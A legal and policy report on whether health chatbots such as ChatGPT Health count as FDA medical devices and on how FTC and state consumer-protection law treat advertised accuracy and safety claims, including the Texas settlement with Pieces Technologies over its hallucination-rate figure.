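Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for questions of every kind. When it announced ChatGPT Health, which can read users' medical records, it said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) notes.

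In 2016 Congress also excluded several kinds of software from the definition. Two of these exclusions matter for chatbots, and the FDA reissued its guidance on both in January 2026.

The exclusion for general wellness covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) gives examples such as an app that plays relaxing music and one that records workouts. Under FDA's policy, a product may also mention some chronic diseases, for example by promoting sleep and exercise that may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. But it does not qualify if it gives treatment guidance or its maker claims clinical accuracy. A chatbot that only plans meals could qualify, but not one that tells a woman with a fever and a stiff neck that she may have meningitis, so this exclusion does not explain why FDA does not review ChatGPT.

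The exclusion for clinical decision support covers software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
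3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions generally fails the last condition because the professional has no time to check. A program that predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is therefore a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a similar program that predicts the risk over a longer period.

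At a town hall in March 2026, an official said that software built on a language model could also meet the last condition (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A product like ChatGPT for Clinicians might therefore fall outside device law when it lists treatment options and cites the studies behind them.

Chatbots for the public cannot use this exclusion. The FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device, although it chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk kinds. ChatGPT Health therefore avoids review because of what OpenAI says the product is for and because the FDA is reluctant to challenge that statement.

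### Products that read medical records

In July 2026 OpenAI rolled out Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*. Whether software is a medical device depends on the kind of data, who gets the answer and what the maker intends the software to do with the data, so reading a medical record is not enough to make it one.

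The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as ordinary medical information, but it treats a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software for clinicians can summarise a radiologist's written report without becoming a device, but it becomes one if it analyses the scan itself. An ordinary photo counts as a medical image if software examines a mole in it for signs of cancer.

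The table applies the guidance to four functions that a chatbot might have.

| What the maker intends the software to do | For a clinician | For a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest treatments from the diagnoses and test results in a record, and show the evidence | Not a device | Device |
| Look for dangerous patterns in readings from a continuous glucose monitor | Device | Device |
| Judge from a photograph whether a mole may be cancerous | Device | Device |
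| Warn that a patient may be having a stroke | Device | Device |

These distinctions work well for software with a single purpose. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. Anyone can ask ChatGPT to do the same calculation, but OpenAI does not sell it for that purpose. A general chatbot can therefore perform many of the functions in the right-hand column while its maker denies intending any of them.

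### Whether the FDA should move the line

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue, in a piece published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, that the FDA already has the power to regulate ChatGPT Health. They point out that when the agency determines a product's intended use, it can consider not only advertising but also the product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about its actual use. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms. If it has not built in safeguards to stop them from using the product for diagnosis, Martin and Peile consider that a design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

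That step is the weakest in their argument. Search engines also don't try to stop people from looking up their symptoms, yet few people would call a search engine a medical device. Their point about records is stronger. Unlike a medical website, a chatbot that has read someone's blood tests gives an answer that seems to be about that person. A company that invites people to upload those tests should also expect them to ask what is wrong with them. Martin and Peile add that people who cannot easily afford a doctor have a financial reason to believe a reassuring answer, even a wrong one.

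Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, opposed regulating chatbots that simply provide information. In January 2026 he said of products like ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. In March he told Healthcare Brew (2026) that society had accepted the risk of occasionally getting inaccurate medical information from either one. The comparison overlooks that Google's list of websites leaves readers to compare sources, while a chatbot gives them one answer about their own case. Makary's view may no longer be the agency's, since by August the FDA had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas.

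Industry groups worry that too much regulation could harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment.

*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, by the advocacy group Free the People, objects to the current rule for a different reason. It argues that because the law depends on intent, a company takes a legal risk if it directly improves its chatbot as a medical product. The wellness guidance partly supports this, since a claim of clinical accuracy is enough to exclude a product from that policy. The rule could also discourage companies from publishing how well their chatbots recognise disease, which would leave buyers with less evidence about new versions.

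Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The same is true of chatbots that are not devices, whose developers can test a new version before anyone else sees it.

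As a compromise, the FDA could regulate the function that interprets a user's records but not the one that answers general health questions. It already assesses device functions separately in products with several functions. OpenAI would then need authorisation for one part of ChatGPT, and perhaps a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for updating it. But the same model performs both functions, so any retraining could affect the regulated part.

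The FDA has not proposed changing which chatbots count as medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the agency's August paper proposes no policy changes and does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

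The European test relies even more on what the manufacturer says. Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by its label, instructions, promotional statements and clinical evaluation. The definition does not include how customers use the product, so Martin and Peile's argument would be harder to make in Europe. The regulation's introduction also excludes general-purpose software, even when hospitals use it. But because promotional statements count, a developer that advertised a new version as better at diagnosing disease could make its chatbot a medical device.

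### What American advertising law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, and it applies the same principles whether or not a product is a medical device. FTC staff explain the rules for health claims in the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022). The guidance covers health apps and treats press releases and interviews as advertising, so a launch announcement that promises better medical answers probably counts as advertising too. The FTC does not approve claims in advance, but a company must have its evidence before making a claim.

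The FTC judges a claim by what reasonable consumers understand, whereas the FDA looks at what the maker intends, so disclaimers are much less useful under FTC rules. In one of the FTC's examples, the maker of a smartphone app says that its flashing lights improve acne, then adds in equally large print that the app is for entertainment only. The FTC considers that disclaimer ineffective because it contradicts the claim. Similarly, a developer that advertised its chatbot as better at recognising heart attacks could not excuse a lack of evidence by adding that the chatbot is not intended for diagnosis.

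Claims about health benefits or safety need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC defines this as research that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The research must also be sufficient in quality and quantity to support the claim when experts consider that research alongside all the other relevant evidence.

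FTC staff generally expect companies to support claims of health benefits with randomised controlled trials in people. Lawyers writing on JD Supra object that courts have never supported this as a default. The staff guidance does not have the force of law, so a court might accept weaker evidence.

#### "70% fewer medical errors than the last version"

The FTC would first ask what this statement conveys. It is literally about the number of errors, but many readers would conclude that dangerous errors had fallen by about 70%, and some would conclude that the chatbot was now safe to rely on. The company needs evidence for every reasonable interpretation.

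Suppose physicians find 100 errors, 10 of them dangerous, in 1,000 answers from the old version. They find 30 errors, 9 of them dangerous, in the new version's answers to the same questions. The company can truthfully report 70% fewer errors, but dangerous errors fell by only 10%. An advertisement that gave only the 70% figure would probably mislead people about the risk they care about most.

The company would not necessarily need a trial with patients to support the literal claim, because physicians can count errors by reading the answers. The FTC's principles for a good trial would still apply, and they are much the same as those for any sound comparison of two versions, with the old version as the control group. The FTC also expects a statistically significant difference to be large enough to matter to patients.

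If the advertisement also suggested that patients suffer less harm, the FTC would probably expect a randomised trial that measured harm. Favourable impressions from doctors would not be enough, because the FTC treats a practitioner's observations of patients as anecdotal evidence.

The company should also have tested the product it advertises. The FTC gives the example of a sports drink with a "clinically tested ingredient". Experts might require a test of the drink itself because it contains other ingredients. Similarly, a result obtained through the programming interface may not support a claim about the app.

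Any important limitation has to appear where people will notice it. A company that counted only the errors its software flagged, as OpenAI did for its 71% figure, should say so next to the number. Online, a link to the explanation is not enough, because readers can skip it. A careful definition in a system card would therefore not correct a misleading headline.

A company that advertises safety should also disclose significant safety risks. If its own tests showed that a new version made fewer factual errors but gave more bad replies about self-harm, an announcement of "safer health answers" that left out the self-harm result could be deceptive.

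The FTC can get an order that stops a deceptive claim and requires evidence for later ones. In some cases it can also obtain corrective advertising, refunds or civil penalties. When versions change every ten weeks, though, the advertised version will probably have been replaced before the case ends. The order's main value would be its effect on claims about later versions.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

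State attorneys general can also act against deceptive claims, and a 2024 Texas case shows what they can require. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company their patients' data in real time.

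The Texas Attorney General's Office said its investigation had found that Pieces's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. It alleged a breach of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law. The two sides filed their agreement in court in late August, according to Holland & Knight (2024), and the attorney general announced it on 18 September. Pieces paid nothing, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024).

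WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the terms of the settlement with Pieces. Whenever Pieces uses a metric or benchmark to advertise its generative AI, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, unless it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or how it tests and monitors them. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and about uses that could cause harm.

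Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that its rate was accurate. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. According to the company, the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucinations, which it graded by severity, and the industry had no common system for doing so. It added that the agreement would end after five years and that the attorney general could cancel it after one. The settlement itself also records that Pieces denies breaking the law (Troutman Pepper, 2024), so it does not establish whether the advertised rate was right.

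The duty to define the metric matters because "1 per 100,000" could mean very different error rates. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day, each containing 50 statements. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would be one every 200 days, while one per 100,000 statements would be one every four days.

The method of calculation matters just as much. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of severe errors per summary was below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, by the rule of three. At three minutes each, one physician would need 15,000 hours to read them. An automated checker would be faster, but the result would depend on how many severe errors it missed.

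The same terms would improve most announcements about new chatbot versions. A developer that claimed 70% fewer errors would have to explain what it counted as an error and how it calculated the reduction, which should reveal the baseline version and the error rates before and after. However, the settlement binds only Pieces. It also requires disclosure rather than a good metric, so a company could comply by honestly describing a weak test. The auditor option could leave customers with less information, because they would learn that an auditor had confirmed the figure but not necessarily how. Hospitals can write both the disclosure duty and the audit into their contracts without waiting for a regulator.

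### Lawsuits and state laws

Patients can also sue over the advice itself. CBS News has covered a lawsuit against OpenAI by a man who alleges that he received bad medical advice. Texas, by contrast, objected to how a company advertised its error rate. A developer could lose a case like the man's without ever having claimed that a version was safer, and it could make a deceptive safety claim that injured nobody.

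States have also passed laws specifically on AI. Martin and Peile counted more than 200 in 48 states by May 2026, most of them about transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Their future is uncertain because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. General consumer-protection laws like the one Texas used are probably less vulnerable to such challenges, since they apply equally to AI and other products.

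### The White House accord and pending bills

Six companies recently accepted obligations that sound relevant to safety claims. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to check its own work, are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

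None of the reported commitments covers the accuracy of medical answers or requires a company to compare a new version with an old one. The standards for internal controls could help indirectly if they required companies to record who approved each release and on what evidence. An auditor could then check whether a developer had seen a decline in its self-harm scores before launch. But an audit of whether a company followed its procedures might not show whether its chatbot recognises a stroke.

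Congress is considering stronger measures, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
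- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

As reported, none of these bills sets a standard for medical accuracy or for claims that one version is safer than another. A regulator with the power to approve models could decide to test their medical answers, but the reported terms do not require it to. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring a comparison. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would involve comparing the capabilities of successive models but not how safely they answer patients.
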